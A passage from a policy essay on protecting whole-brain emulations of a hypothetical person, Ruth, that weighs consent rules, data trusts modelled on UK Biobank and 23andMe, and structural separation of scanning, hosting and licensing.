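A few other laws clearly still apply after death. American health privacy rules protect a patient's records for fifty years, but they bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and a brain preservation company may be none of these. The EU's data protection regulation lets national governments set the rules for dead people's data, and France lets people leave instructions about theirs. The French law is probably the closest to what Ruth needs, although lawmakers had social media accounts in mind. Elsewhere, control may pass to a relative. In 2016 an English judge could honour a dying 14-year-old's wish to be frozen only by putting her mother, rather than her estranged father, in charge of the arrangements.

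If courts recognised a running copy as a person, laws against kidnapping and forced labour would protect the copy directly, whether or not a wiring diagram counts as neural data. But those laws would do little to protect a template that wasn't running.

### Which Ruth decides?

Scanning destroys the brain, so the original Ruth and her first copy will never meet. While scanning remains destructive, the original can hold rights only through instructions she left or people acting for her. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asked in 2014 whether a contract would bind both the person and the copy, whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property, and what an inactive backup would be entitled to.

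If Ruth's heirs inherited the right to her scan as they would a house, they would own the template and, in effect, every emulation run from it. Her nephew could license fifty copies of her even if all fifty objected. Even a living original might be a poor guardian of her copies. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes that every conscious emulation should have a right "to copy (or not copy) oneself", but it also expects that rules will be needed to stop people from enslaving their own copies.

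Giving the whole right to each copy creates a different weakness, because the firm would need only one of them to say yes. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would allow experiments to find a person's psychological weak points, and that whoever ran the experiments could then use the results on every other copy. Suppose a firm starts a copy of Ruth, makes its case for an hour, and deletes her if she refuses. If each new approach has a 1% chance of working, then after 300 attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is:

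1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The attempts would cost about $12 million in computing, and a court would hear only from the version of Ruth who had agreed.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share some rights collectively, just as we hold people to what their earlier selves did. They also expect that the law may need to stop a single copy from selling valuable knowledge that all the copies have. For templates, a sensible version might let each copy decide whether she keeps running and what work she does. New copies or licences would need agreement from every existing copy and would have to respect any limits the original set. A majority vote wouldn't work, because the firm could make more of whichever copy was most agreeable. A paused copy would have to count as a refusal, or the firm could pause the ones who objected. A drawback of unanimity is that one stubborn or frightened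 copy could prevent the others from making a backup.

The original's consent matters most at the start. Nobody can ask a stored template whether it wants to run, because asking requires running it, so somebody has to decide beforehand, and Ruth is the obvious person. But suppose that at seventy she signs a contract for her copy to check designs for ten years, and the copy wakes up, remembers signing it, and refuses. Even if the copy is the same person who made the promise, the living Ruth could have resigned. Courts may award money when an employee breaks a contract, but they very rarely order anyone to work, and it's hard to see why her copy should have less freedom than she did. Ruth had also never been an emulation when she signed, so she knew very little about what she was agreeing to.

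*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary case in which the original volunteers can't consent on the emulation's behalf. A company builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of eager volunteers. It then erases her memories, deceives her about whether she has escaped, and adjusts her mind whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, until she holds the values it wants and feels that they are her own. Emma is not any of the people who volunteered, and if someone later asked for her own consent, her answer would reflect the values the company gave her.

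An original should therefore be able to permit the first start and forbid particular uses, but not overrule a copy who objects. This doesn't settle what to do with a copy who wants to live but won't work to pay for her hosting. Saving her state and pausing her is better than deleting her, but she may not want that either. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that an earlier saved state could approve or veto later changes to a mind, which would give Ruth some defence against being made more obliging. This works only if someone other than the firm runs the earlier state and asks the questions.

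### One willing person is enough

Even perfect consent rules wouldn't stop a captor who could find a volunteer. Suppose 10,000 people have the skills a ruler needs, and each of them, independently, would refuse with probability 0.999. The chance that all of them refuse is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

So the ruler is almost certain to find a volunteer, and on average about ten people would say yes. The chance of finding one would fall to 50% only if no more than about one person in 14,000 were willing. Once one person agrees, the ruler can make as many copies of that person as there are computers to run them.

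The assumption that people decide independently is too simple, since a strong taboo or a professional boycott could make them refuse together. But the ruler can also look for volunteers who are unusually likely to agree, such as party members, relatives or people with large debts. The ruler could even volunteer, because self-ownership does not stop dictators from staffing a government entirely with copies of themselves.

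Bostrom and Shulman warn that if employers want compliance, "an unusually compliant individual" could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, adds that a world of "willing thralls" might be a moral tragedy even if they accepted servitude enthusiastically. The copies might also bring political power. Sandberg asked how societies would allocate votes if people could stuff ballot boxes with copies of themselves, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) considers the very strong claims to resources and influence that mass-produced minds might have. Bostrom and Shulman's later propositions suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. Copies of a consenting volunteer would be legal, so a country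 would have to limit those as well.

A cap on copies would work better than consent alone. If each person could have at most ten copies, the ruler's ten volunteers would fill only 100 of the thousand posts. But a cap overrides the wishes of a volunteer who would happily have a hundred copies, so its justification is Calabresi and Melamed's concern for third parties rather than self-ownership. Enforcing the cap also requires someone to count the copies.

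The best defence of self-ownership is that it protects people even if it doesn't prevent concentration of power. A ban on conscription doesn't stop a government from raising an army of volunteers, but it matters to everyone who would rather not serve. Under a consent rule, the ruler can't legally make Ruth one of their thousand officials against her will, and a dissident has a legal right not to be emulated for interrogation. If the ruler takes power anyway, they may well ignore these rights, but Ruth and the dissident are no worse off for having had them.

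The right also protects people more when a captor would find them harder to replace. With 10,000 possible volunteers, one refusal makes no difference. If only twenty people could do the job and each would refuse with probability 0.999, the chance of finding a volunteer falls to about 2%. If a captor wants a password that only Ruth knows, nobody else's consent helps. Captors will more often want a particular person's secrets than ordinary labour, so one refusal will often block them. It won't block a captor who wants loyal deputies, because that captor is looking for people who are willing.

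### Getting round a refusal

A captor would need Ruth's consent to run her lawfully. Under a property rule, that might mean a single signature on a preservation form from decades earlier. If she could withdraw consent at any time, the captor would need her continuing agreement, or that of whoever spoke for her. A government could remove this requirement by changing the law. Most neural-data rights are in ordinary statutes that a bare majority of legislators can amend, though Chile's constitutional protection is harder to repeal.

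Consent is also easy to ignore in secret. Ruth is dead, her copy may have no way to contact anyone outside the host, and her family can't see into the data centre. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski objects that Sandberg's legal protections would depend on the same kind of ordinary, self-interested people we don't trust with emulations. As a warning, he cites several studies of child protection services that found mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing.

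Chomanski would prefer several private agencies to compete to protect emulations, which would pay them out of their earnings and switch if dissatisfied. Emulated people might also choose their citizenship, so that countries competed for their taxes. This assumes that they could earn a good living. Ruth couldn't cover her own hosting, let alone pay for protection. Chomanski notes that people could instead contract with an agency before their scans, if emulation preserves who they are, and paying in advance would be more realistic for early emulations. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That would work equally well for a paused or isolated human copy. It would give investigators a reason to look for hidden copies, though he admits that they would also profit from there being abuse to find.

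If an investigator found an unauthorised copy of Ruth, a court could order the host to stop and hand her template to someone she had chosen. It could also award damages, perhaps large enough to deter a company. But duplicates might survive, and damages would do little to deter a state that was questioning its opponents.

Ownership would give power to whoever could acquire the owner's rights. An heir could refuse to let Ruth leave an abusive host, or demand money for agreeing. If her scan were ordinary property, her creditors could claim it along with her house, and an executor might have to sell the scan to pay the bill for making it. An inalienable right would protect her scan from creditors, but somebody would still have to exercise that right for her whenever no copy of her was running.

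## The case for placing scans in the care of trustees

A trustee could exercise that right for Ruth. Before she died, she would sign the rights in her future scan over to people legally bound to use them for her benefit, and they could keep refusing offers for as long as the scan lasted. They would also bargain better than she could. Alone, she can only accept or reject the scanning company's standard contract, perhaps while seriously ill. Trustees acting for 10,000 people could advise all of them to go elsewhere until the company changed the contract.

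Trustees might also stop a ruler from making many copies of a single willing volunteer, because a trust that held all 10,000 scans could cap the number of copies even if the volunteers objected. But trustees who can refuse on behalf of 10,000 people may also be able to consent for them, so a captor could corrupt one board instead of persuading each person.

### Delacroix and Lawrence's data trusts

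The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence designed an arrangement like this for ordinary personal data in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). Members would pool the rights that data protection law already gives them, such as the right to see their data, move it elsewhere or have it erased. Independent trustees would use those rights to negotiate with companies and hospitals, on terms that members accepted when they joined. These trustees would hold rights over the data itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees hold a share in a company. Delacroix and Lawrence prefer this to giving people ownership of their data, which they doubt would help much, because hardly anyone has the time or knowledge to keep track of what companies do with it.

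The trustees would owe members undivided loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They could draw a salary but not otherwise profit from the trust. If a member sued, the trustees would have to show they had acted properly, and a court could enforce the trust's terms. Delacroix and Lawrence reject proposals to make technology companies the trustees of their own users' data, because a company can't be wholly loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who owns shares in a drug company and profits from her own prescriptions. By the same reasoning, neither Ruth's scanning company nor her host could be her trustee.

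Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different policies, so that members can switch when they are unhappy. Switching works only if a trust can move its members' data and make the previous holder erase it. When Delacroix and Lawrence wrote, European law gave people only limited rights to move and erase their data and didn't let them hand those rights to a trustee, so governments would have had to change the law. Some data also describes several people, so each trust would need its own rules about what a departing member could take.

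Ruth's death would create further problems. Where data protection rights end at death, she could instead give her trustees contractual rights against the scanning company, because a trust can hold almost any kind of right. A private trust also normally needs a beneficiary who can take the trustees to court, and English law wouldn't count a dead woman or a stored template as one. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that people might put genetic data in trust for their children, but if Ruth's nephew were the beneficiary of her scan, the trustees would owe him undivided loyalty. She would do better with a charity, or with a trust in a place such as Jersey, which allows trusts for a stated purpose if they name someone to enforce it.

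Competition between trusts would also weaken the limit on copies. The ten volunteers could all move to a trust with no limit, and the ruler would need only that trust. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that the law should bind every trust on some matters of public interest. Their example is compulsory sharing of certain health data, but a law could cap copies in the same way.

### How UK Biobank controls access

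Few people have tried data trusts, but biobanks have spent decades looking after samples and records for large numbers of donors. UK Biobank, a charity, holds health data and genome sequences from 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. A June report by a committee of its own board describes how the charity decides who may use the data (UK Biobank, 2026).

UK Biobank's volunteers gave broad consent for researchers anywhere in the world, including those at companies, to use their data for health research in the public interest. They have no say over individual projects, which an access committee decides on for them. Staff check each institution's research record and whether it is under sanctions, and the institution signs a three-year contract that forbids it to pass the data on. UK Biobank removes names, addresses and other identifying details before researchers see the data.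 Each institution must confirm every year that it is obeying the contract, and UK Biobank compares its publications with the approved project.

Until 2024 most researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects did so, promising to delete the files when they finished. Genome sequences were too large to send out, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened an online platform where researchers could analyse them without downloading them. In 2024 it moved nearly all new work there. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files also contained individual volunteers' records.

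### The leaks of 2026

In March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank volunteers' data online dozens of times, typically while sharing their computer code. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, one file held hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's consent, a reporter found their records using only their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, assured volunteers that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years. This is limited reassurance, because someone who identified a volunteer for bad reasons would be unlikely to announce it.

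On 14 April an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that a seller on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, was offering its data. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared genuine, one of them advertising records for all 500,000 volunteers. It linked the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. At one hospital, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and at another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the files before exporting them, and that nobody bought the data.

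UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings, and its account of what happened relies heavily on the hospitals it was investigating. The full board learned of the listings a week after the tip-off. Many volunteers found out from the news after a minister told Parliament on 23 April.

The platform has been closed to researchers for most of the time since. UK Biobank accepted nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team and a rule that a board committee must be told of serious incidents within 24 hours. Every file will have to pass a check before leaving the platform. Staff will do the checks at first, and software will later do most of them, because doing them all by hand would take more than 80 full-time employees. In April, Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* gave the end of 2026 as the likely date for the software, but UK Biobank's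 June timetable says it will be completed between April and June 2027.

The government published its own guidance on genomic data in July. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) says the guidance follows the "Five Safes", a framework for checking separately whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. By October an outside security company had approved the platform, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), and UK Biobank was waiting for the government and the bodies that supply health records to agree to a staged reopening. Under the plan in UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, researchers can't download any results at first, and institutions that haven't met their obligations, including deleting old data, get no access.

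These measures should block the route the sellers used, but they can't retrieve the copies researchers already have. About 700 institutions with expired contracts have not confirmed that they deleted theirs. About 200 others have exemptions from the 2024 ban on downloads. In *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential objects that volunteers can't see which projects are exempt. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that custodians need to keep supervising data after they approve access, and the missing confirmations are a good example of why.

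The volunteers' right to leave put little pressure on UK Biobank. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those it could contact. Perhaps most of the others were satisfied with its response. But some 57,000 volunteers had died since joining and couldn't withdraw.

### Keeping a template on a secure platform

Nobody can take back a leaked genome or template, and a thief could also run the template. Removing identifying details first wouldn't help much. UK Biobank blurs the faces in its brain images, but nobody could remove Ruth's memory of her own name and leave the rest of her intact.

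A secure platform might nevertheless hold templates better than it holds tables, because templates are so large. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying three petabytes would take:

3 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days

A custodian who was watching the network could hardly miss that, although a faster connection or a van full of drives would be quicker.

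A captor may not need to remove the template from the platform. Someone with a borrowed login could start a copy of Ruth there, ask her for a password and remember the answer. A check on outgoing files would find nothing. The custodian would have to control who could speak to her and perhaps record the conversations, though recording them would intrude on the person the custodian was protecting.

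### Iceland's Health Sector Database

UK Biobank at least chose its own researchers and had its volunteers' consent. In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law to put the whole country's medical records into one database, and in January 2000 the government gave a company, deCODE genetics, an exclusive twelve-year licence to build it and profit from it. The law presumed consent unless people filled in a form to opt out. About 20,000 did, roughly 7% of the population. The database would also include dead people's records, and the law gave relatives no right to opt out for them.

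Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, a student, asked the authorities to keep the records of her father, who had died in 1991, out of the database, and they refused. In November 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court decided that she couldn't exercise his rights, but that she had an interest of her own because his records might reveal inherited conditions that she shared. It also found that the law didn't protect privacy as the constitution required. The database would have encrypted identity numbers, but details such as age, home town, education and illnesses could still have identified people. The law also left too many safeguards for officials to work out later.

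deCODE never completed the database. One young woman had defeated a plan that had the support of parliament, the government and a well-funded company, which is encouraging for anyone hoping that courts will protect scans. But the case took more than three years and succeeded before her father's records had gone anywhere. Ruth's nephew would also have a weaker claim, since he shares fewer of her genes. He might do better to argue that her memories contain his secrets.

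### The sale of 23andMe

deCODE also collected genetic data from people who did consent. It went bankrupt in 2009, and its Icelandic business passed to a group of investors and then, in 2012, to the American drug company Amgen. A larger sale of the same kind followed in 2025. 23andMe, an American company that sold DNA tests by post, filed for bankruptcy in March with genetic data on about 15 million people. Its privacy policy had warned customers that a bankruptcy might transfer their data to somebody else. About 1.9 million of them asked the company to delete it.

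The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then won another round with $305 million. On 9 June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop 23andMe from selling the data without each customer's express consent. They argued that a company can't sell people's genetic data as if it were ordinary business property.

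TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy, to let customers delete their data or withdraw from research, and to set up a privacy advisory board. In a later sale or bankruptcy, it could pass the data only to a holder that adopted the same policies. Most of the states then dropped their objections, but a few, including California, did not. The judge approved the sale on 27 June, and it closed in July. Under the deal, 23andMe moved the data into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary, which helped it argue that it wasn't giving the data to a third party.

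The customers probably did better than they would have with many other buyers. But most of them had no part in the sale negotiations that produced these protections, and the sale returned control to a founder whose earlier offers the company's directors had rejected. The right to delete would also help Ruth no more than the deletion order against Emotiv would.

### What brain donors agree to

Brain banks might seem natural trustees, because they already look after thousands of donated brains. Their consent forms typically let them keep tissue indefinitely, study its genes and send samples to approved researchers for medical research that nobody has planned yet. The forms often allow samples to go to companies and laboratories abroad. Donors can withdraw consent while they are alive. In England, relatives can't legally overrule a donor's consent, but a close relative can consent for someone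 who died without making a decision.

Nobody wrote brain banks' consent forms with emulation in mind. Imaging a donor's brain to map its wiring is plausibly medical research, but a donor who hoped to help cure dementia can't be said to have agreed to have the result run as a person. This matters little for most of the brains that banks now hold, because banks commonly freeze one half, preserve the other in chemicals and cut up both. But a brain given under the same form in 2045 might be preserved well enough to emulate. New forms should therefore include separate questions about preserving a brain, scanning it, sharing the scan and running it. Sharing is already a practical issue, since Google and Harvard have published their map of a cubic millimetre of one patient's brain for anyone to download.

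### Bad trustees, empty accounts and court orders

A court can remove a dishonest or incompetent trustee, and in England the Charity Commission can remove a charity's trustees after an inquiry. But somebody has to notice and complain first, which a stored template can't do. Jersey requires its foundations, which are similar to trusts, to have a guardian who checks that the governing council follows the charter. Ruth's trust could have one too, as long as the trustees didn't choose the guardian. The five people who reviewed UK Biobank's leak included the head of its access committee. Their secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, one of the executives they interviewed. An outside risk expert took part, and their report openly describes several failures, but a custodian suspected of copying people would need a more independent investigation.

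Running out of money is probably a greater risk than dishonesty. In the 1970s the Cryonics Society of California ran short of funds and let nine frozen bodies thaw in a cemetery vault near Los Angeles. An endowment could protect a stored template from the same fate. Suppose that storing Ruth's securely costs $100,000 a year and that the endowment earns 3% after inflation:

$100,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $3.3 million

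That is less than a thousandth of even the lower estimate for a first human scan, so whoever pays for the scan could easily add it. The endowment would pay to run her for only about 80 hours, so the trustees would need another source of money before waking her.

Trust law would have helped 23andMe's customers, because creditors of a bankrupt trustee generally can't take what it holds for other people. But trustees can usually pay the proper costs of running a trust out of its assets, so an unpaid host might still have a claim on those assets. The trust's terms should forbid the trustees to borrow against a template and should name a successor in case they fail. Delacroix and Lawrence leave open who would pay the trustees, whether a regulator should oversee them and whether they would need insurance, which could compensate Ruth's family for a lost template but couldn't restore her.

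Even trustees loyal to Ruth would have to obey a court. In 2003 Swedish police investigating the murder of the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, obtained a suspect's blood sample from a biobank set up to test newborn babies for disease. UK Biobank has promised to resist police requests, but it would hand over data if a court ordered it to. Legislators can provide stronger protection. In the US, certificates of confidentiality forbid researchers to reveal identifiable information in legal proceedings without the research participant's consent. A similar law could stop prosecutors from starting a copy of Ruth to question her as a witness, although the legislature could repeal it if it wanted her evidence.

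### Winning over a custodian

If a trust had five trustees who decided by majority, a captor would formally need three of them, along with a host willing to run the copies. In practice, the captor might need only one careless researcher. In the UK Biobank case, the postgraduate needed only a colleague's login, and none of the trustees had agreed to sell anything. Success would give the captor every scan the trust held, whereas a captor would have to deal with 10,000 separate owners one by one. Dividing the scans among several trusts would limit the damage.

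Custodians are also not very good at noticing such things. UK Biobank learned about the listings from a stranger, and warned that the platform's access logs might be incomplete. But an unauthorised copy of Ruth would occupy 20,000 chips, so the trustees could look for one by comparing their own records with the host's electricity and computing bills. They could also publish how many copies they had approved and for what purposes, without naming anyone.

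If the trustees misbehaved, a court could replace them and order the host to send the template to their successors. This is easier than undoing a sale, because the trustees never owned the scans for their own benefit. But the new trustees might have to take the previous holder's word that no other copies remained, as with UK Biobank's old downloads.

The trustees would also decide whether Ruth ever woke up. If they woke her and something went wrong, people would blame them, but hardly anyone would complain if they kept her in storage for another ten years. A captor who wanted to silence her would therefore need only cautious trustees, who could believe they were protecting her.

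## The case for separating scanning, hosting and licensing

Trustees can refuse every offer for Ruth's template, but this protects her only if nobody else can run it. If the company that scanned her kept the file and also owns a data centre, it can start a copy of her without asking the trustees. Structural separation would make that harder by barring any owner from holding more than one of three businesses: scanning brains, hosting copies, and licensing templates (deciding who may run them and on what terms). The licensing body could be a trust like Ruth's, a charity or an ordinary company.

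Separation would sometimes force someone trying to capture the system to take over three organisations instead of one. To emulate a dissident who had never been scanned, they would need a scanning plant, a licence and a host. Ruth has already been scanned, so running her stored template would require only the licensing body and a host. While a copy of Ruth is running, her template is in the host's memory, so a dishonest host could duplicate her without anyone's help.

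The law would therefore also need to say who may keep the file. It could require the scanning company to delete its copy once the licensing body had a good one, and the host to delete its copy when a licence ended. But deletion is hard to prove, as UK Biobank found with its old downloads.

### Khan's argument and Hovenkamp's reply

American lawmakers have often stopped companies in one business from entering a related one. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced, and it later kept banks out of ordinary commerce. Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) argues for similar limits on the largest technology companies. Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, points out that Amazon sells its own goods on the marketplace it runs, so it can see which merchants' products are popular and copy them.

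Khan finds six reasons behind the older rules, and three of them apply well to emulation. One is conflict of interest. If a company with 20,000 idle chips also decides whether anyone may run another copy of Ruth, it has an obvious reason to say yes. A separate licensing body wouldn't profit from filling the chips. It would have a similar motive if it earned a fee for every copy, though, so it should probably charge in some other way.

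The second reason is that ownership is easier to check than behaviour. When American regulators separated telephone companies from data processing, they admitted that they couldn't reliably spot subtle favouritism because even its victims might not notice it, and a paused copy of Ruth couldn't notice anything. The third reason is that separation limits concentrated power. Congress worried that people who controlled both credit and essential goods would have too much influence over the economy and politics, even if they hadn't yet abused it.

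Khan's proposal is narrower than a three-way split of emulation. It would apply only to dominant platforms where they compete with businesses that depend on them. She also accepts that separation may suit relatively few markets. A rule for a new industry with a few small companies would have to rest mainly on the argument about power.

The main published criticism comes from the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021). He imagines a manufacturer that makes 80% of the world's toasters and 75% of its blenders. If a court splits it into a toaster company and a blender company, each keeps its market share, so customers have no more choice than before. Splitting an emulation monopoly would likewise leave separate monopolies in scanning, hosting and licensing.

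This objection is strong if the aim is lower prices, which is how Hovenkamp thinks courts should judge antitrust remedies. He thinks other laws should deal with political power unless it also affects prices, output or innovation. But the purpose of separating scanning, hosting and licensing is to make it harder for anyone to control all three. In the same way, someone trying to corner both toasters and blenders after the split would have to take control of two companies instead of one.

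Hovenkamp's more serious objection is that breaking up an integrated business can destroy real savings. He calls forced separation of Amazon's marketplace "egregious and harmful overkill". A scanning company may not learn that it has been staining tissue badly until somebody tries to run the emulation. If it also owned the host, it could correct the process the same day. Separate companies would need a contract for sharing test results, some of which would reveal people's thoughts. The separation might therefore mean worse scans for early patients, who could not be scanned again.

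Hovenkamp also notes that a simple court order can stop a company from entering a new business, whereas removing it from an existing one may require selling off parts of the company. That favours acting early. Nobody owns a plant that can scan a whole human brain, so a law could keep AI companies from buying one without breaking up any company.

### Separate accounts, managers or owners

Suppose one group owns a scanning plant, a data centre and a licensing office. These businesses could be separated to different degrees. *International Benchmark*, from the Italian telephone company TIM, describes a range from different managers under one owner to completely different owners. Accounting separation, which means keeping separate accounts for each business, is weaker than any of these.

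With separate accounts, each business would keep its own books and charge the other two what it charged outsiders. The data centre would not be allowed to run copies for the group for free or hide their cost in another budget. An auditor might ask who was paying for a particular 20,000 chips. But the group's chief executive could still order all three businesses to run Ruth, as long as somebody recorded the payments.

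With separate management, each business would have its own directors, staff and computers. American regulators imposed a similar rule in 1971, letting larger telephone companies sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own books, officers, staff and equipment. In emulation, the rule would forbid the data centre's managers from opening the template store and the group from paying licensing staff bonuses for keeping its chips busy. The chief executive could no longer order a licence, but the owner could still replace the licensing directors with people who would grant one.

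Separate ownership would remove that power. The group would have to sell two of the three businesses, and none of the three could buy or start a business in another's field. The law should also limit large shareholders who own parts of all three, since otherwise one investor could appoint directors to each.

All three degrees require someone to decide where one business ends and the next begins. The 1971 telephone rules were hard to apply to services that both carried and processed data, and regulators had to redraw the boundary nine years later. Backups would create a similar problem in emulation. A host that saves Ruth's state every night in case of a power cut is storing a new template each time, and storing templates is supposed to be the licensing body's job.

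Governments have tended to find weaker forms of separation disappointing, and the OECD's *Restructuring Public Utilities* (2013) observes that countries often moved to stronger forms as they gained experience. But the OECD also warns that the benefits may not always justify the cost.

### AT&T, European electricity and Openreach

In the 1970s AT&T ran most of America's local and long-distance telephone service and made much of the equipment. The government sued in 1974, alleging among other things that AT&T had refused to connect rivals to its local networks. Under a settlement that took effect in January 1984, AT&T gave up its local companies, which regrouped into seven regional companies. These had to give every long-distance company connections "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to roughly half over the next twelve years.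 Even Hovenkamp counts this break-up as a success, because it opened the parts of the industry where competition could work.

The separation didn't last. In 1996 Congress replaced the settlement with a law that let the regional companies sell long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors. The regional companies also began buying each other. SBC bought two others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. After one more purchase in 2006, the new AT&T and Verizon together owned six of the original seven regional companies and the two largest long-distance businesses. The companies merged openly, with regulators' approval.

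The European Union's separation of electricity grids from power generation has lasted longer. A power company that owned the high-voltage grid could delay connecting a rival's power station, so rules agreed in 2009 gave countries three main options. They could have the company sell the grid, have an independent operator run it, or let the company keep it in a subsidiary with strictly separate management. Under the third option, most of the subsidiary's top managers must have spent the previous three years outside the rest of the group, and they can't work elsewhere in the group for four years after leaving. An emulation law could set similar waiting periods for the licensing body's managers.

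Most EU countries chose separate ownership for at least part of their grid, and the EU kept the three options when it rewrote the rules in 2019. But some companies and governments found ways to soften the rules. France's EDF kept a majority of its grid company under the third option. Germany left companies' activities outside the EU out of its definition of an energy group and exempted some people from the waiting periods, until the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that this broke EU law. The European Commission also let some financial investors hold stakes in both grids and power stations when it saw no real conflict of interest. It is hard to say how much the separation lowered prices, because countries were also linking their grids and subsidising renewable power.

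Britain began by separating management. BT owned the telephone lines that its broadband competitors needed, and in 2005 it avoided a possible break-up by promising to create a division called Openreach, which would serve competitors on the same terms as BT itself. Within three years of Openreach's opening in January 2006, competitors were using their own equipment on more than five million of its lines, up from a few hundred thousand.

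But BT still set Openreach's budget, and in 2016 the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that BT had both the ability and a reason to favour its own businesses. The next year Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused a contract term to reduce the compensation it owed competitors for late installations. BT also agreed in 2017 to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, though BT still owned it. The OECD (2006) had already found several governments strengthening separation because they were unhappy with how integrated companies treated outsiders.

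Openreach's separation became stronger while AT&T's disappeared. Khan points out that, apart from banking, American separations ended once officials decided that new competitors had weakened the old monopoly. A separation rule for brain emulation could end the same way. Once several hosts existed, officials might let one buy a scanning company, even though the merged firm would have just as much power over the people it scanned. The law should say from the start that competition isn't the reason for the rule.

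### Why three owners can charge more than one

Separation can also make emulation more expensive. Suppose buyers would take 100 hours of emulated work if it were free, and one hour less for every dollar on the price. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the work costs nothing to supply. A single owner of all three businesses would earn:

price × (100 − price)

This is highest at a price of $50, when buyers take 50 hours and the owner earns $2,500.

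Now suppose three separate monopolies each add their own charge. If the scanning company and the licensing body charge $25 each, the host earns:

host's charge × (50 − host's charge)

Each of the three companies does best by charging $25 an hour when the other two do, so the buyer pays $75 an hour and takes only 25 hours. Together the companies earn $1,875, less than the single owner earned.

They end up there because each ignores the harm it does to the others. If they start by splitting the $50 price equally, each charges $16.67. If the host then adds $1, buyers take 49 hours instead of 50, and the host's income rises by about $32. But the other two lose $16.67 each, or about $33 together. A single owner would count that loss and leave the price alone.

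The problem comes from monopoly at several stages, and competition would remove it. If rival firms at any stage drove the charge down to cost, which is zero here, the results would be:

| Stages with a separate monopoly | Total price | Hours bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 |
| One | $50 | 50 |
| Two | $66.67 | 33.3 |
| Three | $75 | 25 |

Early emulation would probably be near the bottom of this table. Costs would be so high that there might be only one scanning plant. There would be several possible hosts and perhaps many licensing trusts, but each person's template would be licensed by only one trust.

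Khan accepts that separation can raise prices in this way, but thinks more innovation by independent companies may make up for it. The companies could also agree to charge a fixed annual fee and supply each hour at cost, which would lower the hourly price. A higher price has the advantage of reducing the number of copies, but it would stop families and patients' associations from running people long before it stopped a government.

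Separation would also create pressure to merge. The three companies could earn another $625 by combining, and their customers would pay $25 less per hour. A regulator who looked only at prices and output would have good reason to approve the merger.

### Leaving companies whole but making them serve everyone

A government could instead let one company own the scanning, hosting and licensing businesses, provided that it served all customers on equal terms. The company would have to charge a patients' association the same prices for scanning its members and renting them chips as it charged its own hosting business. This would keep the savings from integration and avoid three separate mark-ups. *Essential Platforms* (Guggenberger, 2020) proposes a version for technology companies in which regulators first ban favouritism and later force competing platforms to work with each other.

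Economists have some reason to prefer this to separation. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, build a model in which banning a marketplace from selling its own goods can hurt consumers, even when the marketplace copies its merchants' products and favours its own. Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, reviews the research on Amazon and finds complicated trade-offs and no clear case for a ban.

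Equal treatment is hard to enforce. America's passenger railway, Amtrak, has a right to use freight companies' tracks, but The Sling, a website about competition policy, describes a long history of track owners delaying Amtrak's trains to let their own go first. Khan gives the example of the news company Bloomberg, which complained in 2011 that the cable company Comcast had put its channel in a bad position, and waited more than two years for a final decision. She adds that smaller businesses may not notice unfair treatment, or may be afraid to complain about a company they depend on.

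A more basic problem with applying equal-access rules to emulation is that they protect customers, and Ruth usually isn't one. A company could follow the rules and still sell fifty copies of her to anyone who paid the standard price. Licensing is supposed to discriminate between buyers, because somebody has to turn away a buyer who wants to interrogate her.

Equal-access duties therefore make sense for scanning and hosting but not for licensing. They would also work well alongside separation, which is how they were mostly used in American railways, telephones and data processing. If hosts had to accept any lawfully licensed template at their normal prices, Ruth's licensing body could move her away from a bad host. Without that duty, another host could quietly refuse to take her.

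### When one government controls all three

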